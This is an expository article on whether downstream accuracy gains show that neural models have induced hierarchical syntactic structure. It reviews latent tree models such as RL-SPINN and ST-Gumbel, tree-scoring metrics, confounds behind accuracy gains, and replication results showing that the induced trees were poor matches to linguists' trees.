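# Whether accuracy gains on downstream language tasks can show that a model has induced hierarchical structure

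## What it means to say that a model has learned hierarchical structure

Hierarchical structure is the grouping of a sentence's words into phrases, and of those phrases into larger phrases, up to the whole sentence. Linguists draw it as a tree. Most language models take in text as a flat sequence and are not given trees. Some researchers have argued that these models learn to build trees anyway, and others have designed models that must build trees to work. A tree is induced if a model assigns it to a sentence without having trained on correct trees.

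The evidence that a model has induced trees is often indirect. The model scores higher than some baseline on a downstream task, such as translation, question answering or sentiment classification, that is scored only on the model's answers, not on any tree. Whether such an accuracy gain can show that the model has induced hierarchical structure depends partly on what "hierarchical structure" means, and researchers have meant at least four things by it.

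A standard example of the structure itself is the sentence "I saw the man with the telescope". Either the man had a telescope, or the speaker looked through one. The words and their order are the same both times, so the difference has to lie in the grouping:

- (I (saw (the (man (with (the telescope)))))): the man had the telescope.
- (I ((saw (the man)) (with (the telescope)))): the speaker looked through it.

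Each pair of brackets encloses a constituent, a group of adjacent words that forms one unit of the sentence and one node of its tree. The phrase "with the telescope" describes the man if "man with the telescope" is a constituent, but describes how he was seen if it joins "saw the man" instead. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, use this sentence to argue that understanding a sentence requires recognising, explicitly or implicitly, which strings of words form meaningful units.

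Linguists have other tests for constituents besides ambiguity. In "the students acted with horror", "with horror" can stand alone as the answer to "How did the students react?", while "the students acted with" answers no question. A single word can also often replace a constituent, as "it" replaces a noun phrase. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, a review of research on syntax in language models, write that hardly anyone now disputes that language has hierarchical structure, though nobody can observe it directly. Even so, a machine may not have to work out the grouping to answer questions correctly, because in most sentences the words alone make one reading far more likely than the other.

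### How the networks combine words

A neural network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and has to combine the vectors of a whole sentence to predict an answer. A recurrent network processes the sentence from left to right, computing a new state at each word from the word's vector and the previous state. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with a memory cell and gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new material to write and how much of the result to pass on. The state after the last word can serve as a vector for the sentence.

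Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, extended this design from sequences to trees. Their Tree-LSTM takes a sentence together with a tree and works upwards from the leaves. In the version for constituent trees, the words enter only at the leaves. At each node above them, the network takes the states *h*<sub>L</sub> and *h*<sub>R</sub> of the left and right child and computes from them a candidate update *u*, an input gate *i*, an output gate *o* and two forget gates, *f*<sub>L</sub> and *f*<sub>R</sub>, one for each child. It then combines the children's memory cells:

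*c* = *i* ⊙ *u* + *f*<sub>L</sub> ⊙ *c*<sub>L</sub> + *f*<sub>R</sub> ⊙ *c*<sub>R</sub>

*h* = *o* ⊙ tanh(*c*)

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Because each child has its own forget gate, the network can keep most of one child's content and drop most of the other's, for instance favouring a verb phrase over the noun phrase next to it. The state at the top node is the sentence vector.

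If the tree for the telescope sentence has the speaker looking through the telescope, a Tree-LSTM composes "the man" and then "saw the man", composes "the telescope" and then "with the telescope", joins the two phrases, and adds "I". If the tree gives the man the telescope, it combines "man" and "with the telescope" before adding "saw". The words and the trained parameters are the same, but the sentence vectors differ. The tree comes from outside the network, usually from a parser, a program trained on trees drawn by linguists. On a dataset of film reviews that came with trees, Tai and colleagues reported 51.0% accuracy in five-way sentiment classification for the constituent Tree-LSTM, against 49.1% for the best of their sequential LSTMs.

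The plain LSTM is a special case of the Tree-LSTM in which the tree is a simple chain. Similarly, Williams and colleagues point out that a tree-building model that always branches left is roughly equivalent to a sequential recurrent network. In a left-branching tree, such as ((((((I saw) the) man) with) the) telescope), each new word joins everything before it. This tree is trivial, meaning that a fixed rule builds it regardless of the words. Right-branching trees, and balanced trees that repeatedly halve the sentence, are trivial in the same sense. A trivial tree can still be correct. For example, the right-branching tree for this sentence is exactly the bracketing in which the man has the telescope.

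The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, updates the vector at every position in each layer with a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions, and it computes the weights from the vectors themselves. A model that predicts the next word can draw only on earlier positions. Any word can therefore draw on a distant one in a single step, and the design does not dictate the order in which words are combined. If a transformer uses a tree, the tree has to exist as a pattern in which words affect which others. According to *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026), language models produce largely well-formed sentences, but their weights and states do not contain parse trees or grammar rules in the form that classical linguistics gives them.

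Latent tree learning returns to explicit trees but does not train on trees annotated by linguists. Wu (2022), in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, gives two main reasons for this. Annotated trees require expert labour and remain expensive, especially for languages with few resources, and the trees that linguists draw may not be the best ones for the task. A latent tree model has one component that chooses a tree and another, often a Tree-LSTM, that composes the sentence along it. One common design starts with the separate words, composes every adjacent pair, scores the candidates, keeps the best one as a new constituent and repeats until a single vector remains. A classifier then predicts the answer from that vector. The prediction error is the only training signal for both components, although some versions train on predicting text instead.

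Such a model is awkward to train because choosing a tree is a discrete decision. A tiny change in the scores usually leaves the chosen tree unchanged, so the gradient, which the training procedure uses to adjust the parameters, is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the choice changes. Wu groups the remedies into three families: substituting an artificial gradient, replacing the single choice with a weighted blend of many trees, and sampling trees at random to estimate which ones help. Some of the resulting models have scored higher than comparable models that used a conventional parser's trees, and people have taken this kind of result as a sign of learned structure.

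### Four claims behind one phrase

The weakest claim is that the model's computation is tree-shaped, meaning that it combines small pieces into larger ones until one piece covers the sentence. This is true of a Tree-LSTM by construction, whatever tree it receives, and of a plain LSTM, whose left-to-right computation forms a left-branching tree. Both have this property before training, so they cannot have learned it. Whether a transformer has it must be tested. Murty, Sharma and Andreas (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, devised a way to measure how closely a tree-structured network could approximate a given transformer. The transformers they trained on three tasks became more tree-like during training, and the more tree-like ones did better on tests that recombine familiar parts in new ways. Their trees matched those of supervised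 parsers in only some cases, so a network's computation can be tree-like without following the tree that a linguist would draw.

The claim that the tree matches linguists' trees is separate and stronger. Researchers usually test it against the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences, many from the *Wall Street Journal*, for which linguists drew the trees by hand. Where no hand-drawn trees exist, they use the output of a parser trained on the Treebank, which adds the parser's own mistakes. The comparison also depends on a theory of syntax. Some linguists group words into constituents, while others link single words to each other, such as a verb to its subject. Kulmizev and Nivre note that converting one kind of analysis into the other usually loses information. They also describe an experiment in which researchers tried to recover two different styles of word-to-word tree from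 the same models. The two styles did about equally well on some collections of sentences, but one did clearly better on others. A poor match with the Penn Treebank is therefore weak evidence that a model has no structure.

This leaves room for the claim that the tree follows some other grammar, one that suits the task. Williams and colleagues use "grammar" to mean a strategy for assigning trees to sentences. The claim needs some constraint, or any unusual tree could be defended as a new theory of English. Williams and colleagues propose consistency as the constraint. If a model beats its baselines because it has found a better grammar than the Treebank's, separate training runs of that model should find roughly the same grammar. They doubt that Treebank grammar is strictly optimal for any task, but they would expect a good grammar for sentence understanding to share recognisable features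 with it, because the case for units such as the noun phrase is so strong. Consistency is not sufficient, though, because a model that always branches left is perfectly consistent but has learned nothing about English.

The last claim is that the model's answers depend on the tree. A model could build sensible trees every time and still get its answers from the words alone. Testing for dependence requires changing the tree, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the answers change. Dependence is close to what most people mean when they say a model "uses" syntax, and it comes in stronger and weaker forms. Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish whether a model does learn some aspect of syntax, whether it can, and whether it needs to in order to do a given task. A single sound positive result is enough to show that a model can learn it, but need is much harder to establish. If extra syntax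 improves the score, that shows improvement is possible, but not whether there was another way to get it. A finding that extra syntax makes no difference is informative only if the model learned the syntax and that knowledge affected its behaviour on the task.

These claims can be true or false almost independently. Suppose a latent tree model produces left-branching trees in every run. Its computation is tree-shaped and its trees are consistent. Its answers might well change if it were forced to use balanced trees, so they could also depend on the trees it produces. But those trees disagree with the Treebank on most English sentences, and hardly anyone would say that the model had discovered the structure of English.

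### Scoring one tree against another

Bracketing F1 measures how much the constituents of two trees overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100. Single words are left out because every tree contains them. Precision, *P*, is the percentage of the model's constituents that are also in the reference tree. Recall, *R*, is the percentage of the reference tree's constituents that are also in the model's tree. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If every constituent in both trees has exactly two children, each tree over *n* words has *n* − 1 constituents, so precision, recall and F1 are equal.

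A reasonable reference tree for the sentence "the old man slept late" is ((the (old man)) (slept late)). The right-branching tree is (the (old (man (slept late)))).

| Constituent | Reference tree | Right-branching tree |
|---|---|---|
| the old man slept late | yes | yes |
| the old man | yes | no |
| old man | yes | no |
| slept late | yes | yes |
| old man slept late | no | yes |
| man slept late | no | yes |

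If the whole sentence counts as a constituent, the trees share two of four constituents and F1 is 50. Every tree contains the whole sentence, so that match is guaranteed. If it is excluded, the trees share one of three and F1 is 33. The 17-point gap comes only from the choice of convention, and it is larger than many real differences between models.

The score also depends on whether the reference tree is binary, and linguists' trees are not always. The Penn Treebank would leave "the old man" as one flat group of three words, without "old man" as a smaller group. Against that reference, the right-branching tree scores 40 if the whole sentence is not counted as a group. Williams and colleagues avoid this mismatch by converting the Treebank trees to binary form before scoring. Trivial trees also match parts of the reference by chance. Against the binary reference, the left-branching tree scores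 33, and a balanced tree, (((the old) man) (slept late)), scores 67. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of trivial trees on the same sentences under the same convention.

The measure also does not distinguish important disagreements from minor ones. The two telescope trees give the sentence different meanings, but they share three of their five constituents, for an F1 of 60.

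Self-F1 applies the same arithmetic to two induced trees, so it needs no tree from a linguist. Researchers train the same model several times from different random starts, have each copy parse the same sentences, and average the bracketing F1 over every pair of copies. If one run gave "the old man slept late" the reference tree above and another gave it the right-branching tree, that sentence would contribute 33. Self-F1 is the measure for the claim about a consistent grammar, and it needs its own baselines. Williams and colleagues found that trees built by merging neighbours at random reached a self-F1 of 32.6, while balanced trees scored 100, because a fixed rule always gives a sentence the same tree. A low self-F1 can therefore count against the idea that a model has found a grammar, but a high one cannot confirm it until researchers have ruled out a trivial rule.

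### Tests that score answers

Work on latent trees most often uses textual entailment as its downstream task. Given one sentence, the model decides whether a second sentence must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or might be either (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, which has 570,152 such pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence for each label. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". MultiNLI has about 433,000 pairs in the same style, with longer and more varied sentences. Its first sentences come from nine sources which, according to *Lost in Inference* (2024), aim to cover the full range of American English, spoken and written. On both corpora,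 a model's score is the percentage of pairs it labels correctly.

Other tests target grammar directly, and many of them use minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model should assign the grammatical one a higher probability. A classic example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". A rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun picks "is", because "cabinet" is singular, while a rule that matches it to the head of the subject phrase picks "are". BLiMP, by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), contains 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs covering twelve areas of English grammar. Its score is the percentage of pairs a model gets right, so guessing earns 50. Some pairs can be solved without a tree. In "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", the subject noun is right next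 to the verb, so the nearest-noun rule also picks the correct form.

*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) introduced the 34 syntactic generalisation (SG) suites, later renamed SyntaxGym. They compare how probable a particular word or phrase is under a model across several versions of a sentence. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", for instance, "found" should be more probable when "who was" comes before "kicked". Most items count as correct only if several such comparisons all come out as predicted, so random guessing scores about 25%. Papers usually report one average over classes of phenomena; *GiLT* (2026), for example, averages six.

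In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran both grammar tests and eleven downstream tasks on models that generate each sentence together with its tree. The models train on a parser's trees instead of inducing their own, so the study can only test whether having a tree helps.

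## Why higher accuracy does not by itself imply learned structure

The argument from accuracy starts from the fact that sentences have hierarchical structure and their meaning depends on it, as the telescope sentence shows. A latent tree model must group the words before it can answer, and it learns how to group them only from whether its answers are right. It can go wrong in many ways, since a ten-word sentence has 4,862 possible binary trees. So if the model scores higher than similar models, including ones that use a conventional parser's trees, the natural explanation is that it has learned groupings that reflect sentence structure.

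In *Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures*, Choi, Yoo and Lee (2018) conjectured from their model's lead on sentiment classification that the trees it built helped it encode sentences more efficiently than parse trees would. Their Gumbel Tree-LSTM is a latent tree model that repeatedly merges the best-scoring pair of neighbours. It reached 53.7% on five-way sentiment classification, against the 51.0% that Tai and colleagues had reported for their Tree-LSTM. With 300-dimensional vectors, it reached 85.6% on SNLI, against 83.2% for SPINN, a tree network trained on a parser's trees. The trees also seemed to suit the task. Given the same sentence, a model trained on entailment grouped "i love this" first, while one trained on sentiment grouped "this very much" first.

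### From behaviour to mechanism

A model could score higher without having found better trees. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, analyse the same pattern of reasoning in neuroscience, where researchers compare neural networks with brains. It is reasonable to say that if a network works as the brain does, its outputs will match human data, but it does not follow that a network whose outputs match human data works as the brain does. This mistake is called affirming the consequent. The argument from accuracy makes it too, by starting from the reasonable claim that a model that has found the hierarchy will score higher and concluding that a model that scores higher has found the hierarchy.

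Guest and Martin illustrate the point with two clocks that look identical from the outside, one with clockwork inside and one with a microchip. Nobody can learn about the clockwork by opening the digital one. A benchmark score is weaker evidence of internal mechanism than a clock face, because it compresses thousands of answers into one number, and two models with the same score may get different questions right. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls it the "ascription fallacy" to credit an artificial system with the competence that explains the same behaviour in people. The paper concludes that the success of Centaur, a language-model-based system that reproduces human behaviour on a wide range of tasks written in words, makes it at most a good emulator of that behaviour.

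Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish competence, the knowledge and internal rules behind an ability, from performance, the observable behaviour. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), evaluations of machine learning models often fail to separate the two, taking good benchmark scores as proof of competence and bad ones as proof that it is missing.

Scientists often infer causes from effects by comparing the available explanations and accepting the best one, which is called abduction. Guest and Martin acknowledge that abduction has the same logical form as the fallacy of affirming the consequent, and say it works only when there are good explanations to choose from. Whether an accuracy gain supports learned structure therefore depends on how well learned structure explains the gain compared with the alternatives, and there are many alternatives for tree models.

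### Other causes of an accuracy gain

A tree model may outperform its baseline only because it has more parameters or does more computation. When Choi and colleagues enlarged their model from 262,000 to 2.9 million parameters and made some changes to its training, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 82.6% to 85.6%. A model can also do more computation with the same number of parameters. A syntactic language model writes the tree's brackets among the words, and each bracket gives the transformer another position at which to process the sentence before it predicts the next word. The extra steps might help even if the brackets were in the wrong places.

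A model that favours shallow trees could learn more easily even if none of its phrases made sense, because the error signal in training tends to fade at each step from the answer back to the words. Suppose each step preserves 80% of the signal (an invented figure). In a left-branching tree over 16 words, the first word is 15 steps from the top and receives about 4% of the signal. In a balanced tree, every word is four steps from the top and receives 41%.

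Li, Luong and colleagues (2015), in *When Are Tree Structures Necessary for Deep Learning of Representations?*, give the example of the review "simple as the plot was, i still like it a lot". They count 12 steps from the error back to "simple" in an ordinary recurrent network, but only 8 if the network processes the two clauses separately and then joins them. Their sequential model, which split sentences at punctuation in this way, averaged 50.7% over 20 runs on five-way sentiment classification. A Tree-LSTM with parse trees averaged 50.4%, so splitting at punctuation worked about as well as using full trees.

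Many tree models first run an LSTM over the sentence, so each leaf of the tree already carries information about the surrounding words, and the tree itself may add little. This leaf LSTM raised the accuracy of the 300-dimensional Gumbel Tree-LSTM from 84.4% to 85.6%. The 1.2-point gain is half of the model's 2.4-point lead over SPINN, although SPINN has a sequential component of its own.

How much trees appear to improve accuracy depends on the baseline. *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) compares several encoders on ten tasks, including English–Chinese translation scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Latent trees alone scored 17.4, and latent trees over a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions, scored 22.3. The combination beat a one-directional LSTM by 3.2 points but a bidirectional LSTM without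 a tree by only 1.0.

A tree determines how many compositions separate each word from the sentence vector. In the right-branching tree (the (old (man (slept late)))), "the" passes through one composition and "late" through four, so the first words stay closest to the sentence vector. Shi and colleagues argue that this helps when the model has to write a sentence from left to right, because a mistake in the first words harms everything after them. A left-branching tree favours the last words instead. Either preference can raise a score even if the model has learned nothing about phrases.

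If a model can solve most of a benchmark by matching words, better word matching will raise its accuracy. *Representation in large language models* describes a 2019 finding that BERT, a widely used transformer, tended to judge that one sentence entailed another whenever the second used only words from the first. By that rule, "the dog chased the cat" entails "the cat chased the dog".

Training the same model twice gives different scores because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Williams and colleagues ran each of their models five times with different settings. On MultiNLI's development set, the Gumbel model averaged 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and its best run reached 70.0%. That is about the best score expected from chance, since the highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With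 this much variation, comparing the best of five runs of a new model with a single run of a baseline would give the new model an advantage of almost a point by chance alone.

Baselines copied from older papers are another source of apparent gains. Choi and colleagues' SNLI comparison includes an LSTM with 300-dimensional vectors at 80.6%, a figure taken from a 2016 paper. When Williams and colleagues trained an LSTM of the same width themselves, it scored 82.6%, two points higher without any trees. A lead can also shrink when it is averaged over repeated runs. Tai and colleagues' Tree-LSTM beat their best sequential LSTM by 1.9 points on sentiment, but Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model 20 times and found an average lead of 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9 for each model.

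### The inference as odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a gain should change anyone's mind. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(gain | structure) / P(gain | no structure)

The prior odds describe how plausible the claim was before the experiment. P(gain | structure) is the probability of seeing the gain if the model has learned structure, and P(gain | no structure) is the probability of seeing it anyway, from another cause. "Structure" needs a specific definition, such as a consistent grammar, because the same gain can be strong evidence for one claim about structure and weak evidence for another.

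Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a latent tree model has learned a consistent grammar, and a 90% chance of an accuracy gain if it has. The model beats its baseline by five points. The researcher then trains a control of the same size, with the same amount of computation but no meaningful trees. The control gains 4.5 points in one case and nothing in the other.

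| | Control gains nearly as much | Control gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| P(gain given structure) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(gain given no structure) | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | 1.125 | 18 |
| Posterior odds | 0.28 | 4.5 |
| Probability of structure | 22% | 82% |

The model gains five points in both columns. When the control does nearly as well, the researcher's confidence that the model has learned hierarchical structure rises only from 20% to 22%. A larger gain would be stronger evidence only if other causes were unlikely to produce one that large.

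Adding benchmarks does not necessarily fix this. If the model gained on ten tasks and each gain contributed a likelihood ratio of 1.125, multiplying them would give about 3.2 and raise the probability of structure to 45%. But the multiplication is valid only if the results are independent both when structure is present and when it is absent. A leaf LSTM or a shorter path would raise the scores on all ten tasks, so the ten gains are little more evidence of structure than one.

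P(gain | no structure) also covers causes that nobody has thought of, which makes it easy to underestimate. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gives an example from an experiment in which groups of language model agents had to settle on a shared name for something. They agreed at the 50th interaction, the earliest point at which the test could detect agreement, and the researchers first concluded that the agents were retrieving a name they already favoured rather than negotiating. The researchers then gave each agent the list of candidate names in its own random order. The models still converged on the same name, but most needed 75 to 129 interactions, and one took 14 to 24 times as long as before and failed to converge in one of three runs. The shared order of the list had hidden a real negotiation. The paper concludes that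 a benchmark of outcomes supports a claim about mechanism only if the experimenters vary the parts of the set-up that could produce the same outcome for another reason.

### When a gain would be good evidence

An accuracy gain is good evidence of learned structure if other causes could not have produced it. This depends first on the task, which a model should be unable to do well without hierarchy. Li and colleagues found that tree models helped mainly on tasks that link distant words, such as identifying how two nouns in a long sentence are related. Even on these tasks the evidence is ambiguous, because the gain could come from the tree's shorter path between distant words. A better task would be one where a shortcut based on linear word order gives the wrong answer.

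To credit an accuracy gain to structure, one also has to show that matched controls without that structure do not produce the same gain. Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025) ran such a control in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, using models that train on a parser's trees. A plain transformer scored 64.1 on the syntactic generalisation suites, and a transformer of similar size that also generated the parser's trees scored 73.1. To check whether the longer sequences alone explained the gain, they trained the same design on trivial trees. It scored 54.2 with left-branching trees and 42.5 with right-branching ones. Those trees are binary and contain at least as many brackets as the flatter parse trees, so extra computation cannot account for the nine-point gain. Real syntax is the better explanation, but the model got it from the parser rather than discovering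 it.

The model with trees also summarised news articles better, averaging 20.9 on ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, against 18.8 for the plain transformer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tree models may be better at generating text, or may have benefited from being given parse trees of the article, which the plain model was not given. They report no trivial-tree control for this task, so the summarisation gain is much weaker evidence than the grammar gain.

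Finally, the gain should disappear when someone gives the trained model wrong trees and changes nothing else. The experimenter also has to check that the model didn't fail only because the input was unfamiliar, for example by making an equally large change that keeps the important phrases intact. Passing this test is not enough, since a model that relies on left-branching trees could also pass it.

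### When there is no gain

If an accuracy gain raises the odds that a model has learned structure, the absence of a gain must lower them. Guest and Martin point out that researchers often ignore the second inference when they compare neural networks with the brain. They treat a network's successes as evidence that it resembles the brain, but when it fails in ways that people do not, they conclude that it needs different training or a different design.

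But the drop can be small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model with structure shows a gain only half the time, and a model without structure 5% of the time. A gain multiplies the odds of structure by 10, while no gain multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. If the probability of structure starts at 20%, finding no gain lowers it only to 12%.

A model with structure might show no gain because the task does not require structure or because the baseline has it too. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks learn some syntax from downstream tasks without explicit trees, and they state that they are not claiming parse trees are useless. A test can also fail to detect an ability that a model has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that cannot answer in the format a test requires but assigns the right probabilities to the alternative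 answers. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that a model may receive "strawberry" as three chunks of text and have no direct access to its letters, so failing a spelling question is weak evidence about its ability to reason.

Zhao and colleagues wrote out the same parser's trees in several formats and trained a transformer on each, so each model was given hierarchical structure. With binary trees written bottom-up, closing each bracket after its contents, the model scored 78.6 on the grammar suites. With the original, flatter trees in the same order, it scored 36.0, far below the plain transformer trained without trees.

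## Latent tree models that beat their baselines, and the trees they learned

In 2016 and 2017, three groups reported that neural networks that choose their own trees did better on downstream tasks than similar networks that use a parser's trees. *Learning to Compose Words into Sentences with Reinforcement Learning* (Yogatama, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) compared the two on four tasks. The latent trees did better on all four, including two-way sentiment classification (86.5% against 85.3%) and SNLI (80.5% against 78.5%). *Jointly Learning Sentence Embeddings and Syntax with Unsupervised Tree-LSTMs* (Maillard, Clark and Yogatama, 2017) reported 81.6% against 81.5% on SNLI. Choi and colleagues reported the largest lead, for their Gumbel Tree-LSTM.

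Some of these leads depended on weak baselines. In the SNLI experiment of Yogatama and colleagues, the network with a parser's trees also scored below one that read from left to right (80.2%), so the latent trees gained only 0.3 points over using no tree. Maillard and colleagues also tested their model on finding a word from its dictionary definition. For words not seen in training, the right answer had a median rank of 40 out of 66,000, against 79 with a parser's trees. But the dataset had no punctuation, which they think made the parser less accurate, and a right-branching tree, which needs no parser, reached a median rank of 51.

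### Two ways to learn a parser from answers

The model of Yogatama and colleagues, which later papers call RL-SPINN, reads a sentence from left to right and keeps a stack, a pile of pieces that it can change only at the top. At each step it either shifts, which puts the next word on the stack, or reduces, which takes the top two pieces off, composes them with a Tree-LSTM and puts the result back. A sentence of *n* words needs *n* shifts and *n* − 1 reduces, and every valid sequence of actions gives exactly one binary tree. For "the old man slept late", the sequence shift, shift, shift, reduce, reduce, shift, shift, reduce, reduce gives ((the (old man)) (slept late)).

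A small network takes the top two pieces and the next word as input and assigns a probability to each action. During training, the model draws its actions at random from these probabilities, builds the tree, and answers the question. The reward is the log-probability the model assigned to the right answer. The REINFORCE algorithm then makes the actions more likely if the reward was high and less likely if it was low. All nine actions in the example share one reward, which comes only at the end, so the model needs many examples to learn which ones helped.

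The Gumbel Tree-LSTM, or ST-Gumbel, does not have to build its tree from left to right. For "the old man slept late" it begins with four candidates: "the old", "old man", "man slept" and "slept late". It composes each with the Tree-LSTM to get a vector *h*<sub>i</sub>, and compares that vector with a trained query vector *q*. The probability of choosing candidate *i* is:

*v*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*q* · *h*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*q* · *h*<sub>j</sub>)

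If the model chooses "old man", that phrase replaces the two words, leaving four pieces and three candidates. The model repeats the process until one piece is left.

In testing, the model picks the most probable candidate. In training, it samples each candidate with probability *v*<sub>i</sub> by adding Gumbel noise to each log *v*<sub>i</sub> and taking the largest result. Because this choice is discrete, the "straight-through" part of the method (the ST in the name) computes the gradient as if the model had used a weighted blend of all the candidates. The gradient is only approximate, but every merge gets its own training signal, and training took a few hours instead of days.

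The model of Maillard and colleagues computes a vector for every string of adjacent words in the sentence. Where a string can be split in several ways, it averages the possible compositions instead of choosing one, giving more weight to those with higher scores. As training goes on, it concentrates the weight on fewer options until it is close to using a single tree.

### The replication

None of these papers evaluated the quality of the trees in much depth. Williams and colleagues investigated whether the models succeeded because they had learned a consistent grammar. They rebuilt RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel in one codebase, with the same word vectors and kind of classifier, and trained them on SNLI alone and on SNLI combined with MultiNLI, which together have nearly a million sentence pairs. They ran each model five times and reported the test accuracy of the run that did best on the development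 set.

Each latent tree model had a counterpart that differed only in how it learned to parse. For RL-SPINN this was SPINN, which learns to copy the shifts and reduces of the Stanford Parser, a conventional parser. For ST-Gumbel it was SPINN-NC, a version of SPINN that composes phrases in the same way as ST-Gumbel. Williams and colleagues also trained Tree-LSTMs that had no parser of their own, using trees from the Stanford Parser, balanced trees, or trees built by merging neighbours at random. The remaining baseline was an LSTM with no tree.

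| Model | Source of trees | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | none | 82.6 | 69.1 |
| SPINN | learned from the Stanford Parser | 81.9 | 66.9 |
| SPINN-NC | learned from the Stanford Parser | 81.6 | 68.1 |
| Tree-LSTM | given by the Stanford Parser | 81.9 | 68.2 |
| Tree-LSTM | balanced | 81.9 | 68.2 |
| Tree-LSTM | random | 81.6 | 68.0 |
| RL-SPINN | learned from the task | 81.7 | 67.3 |
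| ST-Gumbel | learned from the task | 83.3 | 69.5 |

The RL-SPINN result did not replicate. RL-SPINN was 0.2 points behind SPINN on SNLI and 0.4 points ahead on MultiNLI, and the LSTM beat both models. The ST-Gumbel result did replicate. ST-Gumbel beat SPINN-NC by 1.7 points on SNLI and 1.4 on MultiNLI, and it was the only tree model to beat the LSTM, by 0.7 and 0.4 points. SNLI's test set has 10,000 pairs, so a 0.7-point lead is 70 answers. Each score is the best of five runs.

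The gain also depended on a component unrelated to trees. The models that learn to parse used a bidirectional GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, in place of the leaf LSTM. Without the GRU, ST-Gumbel improved slightly on SNLI, to 83.7%, but fell to 67.5% on MultiNLI, just below SPINN-NC's 67.8%. One of its five runs did badly enough to lower the average accuracy on the development set to 63.5%.

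Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin (2019), in *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics*, tuned the public code of Choi and colleagues, ran it with five random starts, and got somewhat lower scores than the published ones. The model averaged 84.9% on SNLI, against the published 85.6%, and 51.6% on five-way sentiment classification (standard deviation 0.8), against the published 53.7%. On the sentiment task, its lead over the Tree-LSTM with a parser's trees shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6. The original lead had been one of the main reasons to think that the latent trees were better than a parser's.

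### What the trees looked like

Williams and colleagues then had the trained models parse the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank and the MultiNLI development set. The table gives each model's average over five runs. Only the first column of scores is measured against trees that linguists drew by hand. Depth is the average number of steps from the top of the tree to a word.

| Model | F1 with Treebank | F1 with Stanford Parser | F1 with left-branching trees | Self-F1 | Depth |
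|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINN | 53.4 | 70.2 | 19.3 | 71.5 | 6.2 |
| SPINN-NC | 54.3 | 70.5 | 19.2 | 73.2 | 6.1 |
| ST-Gumbel | 19.0 | 23.7 | 32.6 | 49.9 | 4.1 |
| RL-SPINN | 13.2 | 18.8 | 95.0 | 92.7 | 8.6 |
| Random trees | 21.3 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 32.6 | 4.4 |
| Balanced trees | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.7 | 100.0 | 3.9 |

The two models that had learned from the Stanford Parser had not trained on news text, and they reached only about 54 on the Treebank. The latent tree models did worse than random trees. The best of the five ST-Gumbel runs scored 20.1, below the random score of 21.3. ST-Gumbel recovered 18.8% of the Treebank's noun phrases, compared with 22.3% for random trees, and 9.9% of its prepositional phrases, compared with 16.0%. Li, Mou and Keller (2019) reran ST-Gumbel in *An Imitation Learning Approach to Unsupervised Parsing*. Measured against the Stanford Parser's trees, it scored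 21.9, while balanced trees scored 22.0.

RL-SPINN's trees were stable, with a self-F1 of 92.7, because almost all of them were left-branching. Most of the exceptions were in sentences of fewer than seven words. A shift-reduce model can build a left-branching tree just by reducing whenever there are two pieces on the stack, whatever the words are, and it can learn to do this by giving one parameter a high value. The high self-F1 therefore doesn't show that RL-SPINN learned a grammar.

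Havrylov and colleagues attribute this to the two parts of the model learning at different speeds. The Tree-LSTM learns from exact gradients, while the parser learns more slowly from noisy rewards. The Tree-LSTM therefore adapts early to whatever trees the parser happens to produce, and other trees then score worse because the Tree-LSTM has had little training on them.

The trees in Yogatama and colleagues' original paper were less extreme, with an F1 of 41.7 against the Stanford Parser's trees on SNLI. Yogatama and colleagues noted that the trees leaned left overall. They found sensible phrases in them, such as "a boy" and "wearing sunglasses", but also fragments such as "playing frisbee in" and "outside a". Williams and colleagues could produce similar trees by tuning for them, but got left-branching trees when they chose settings by task accuracy alone.

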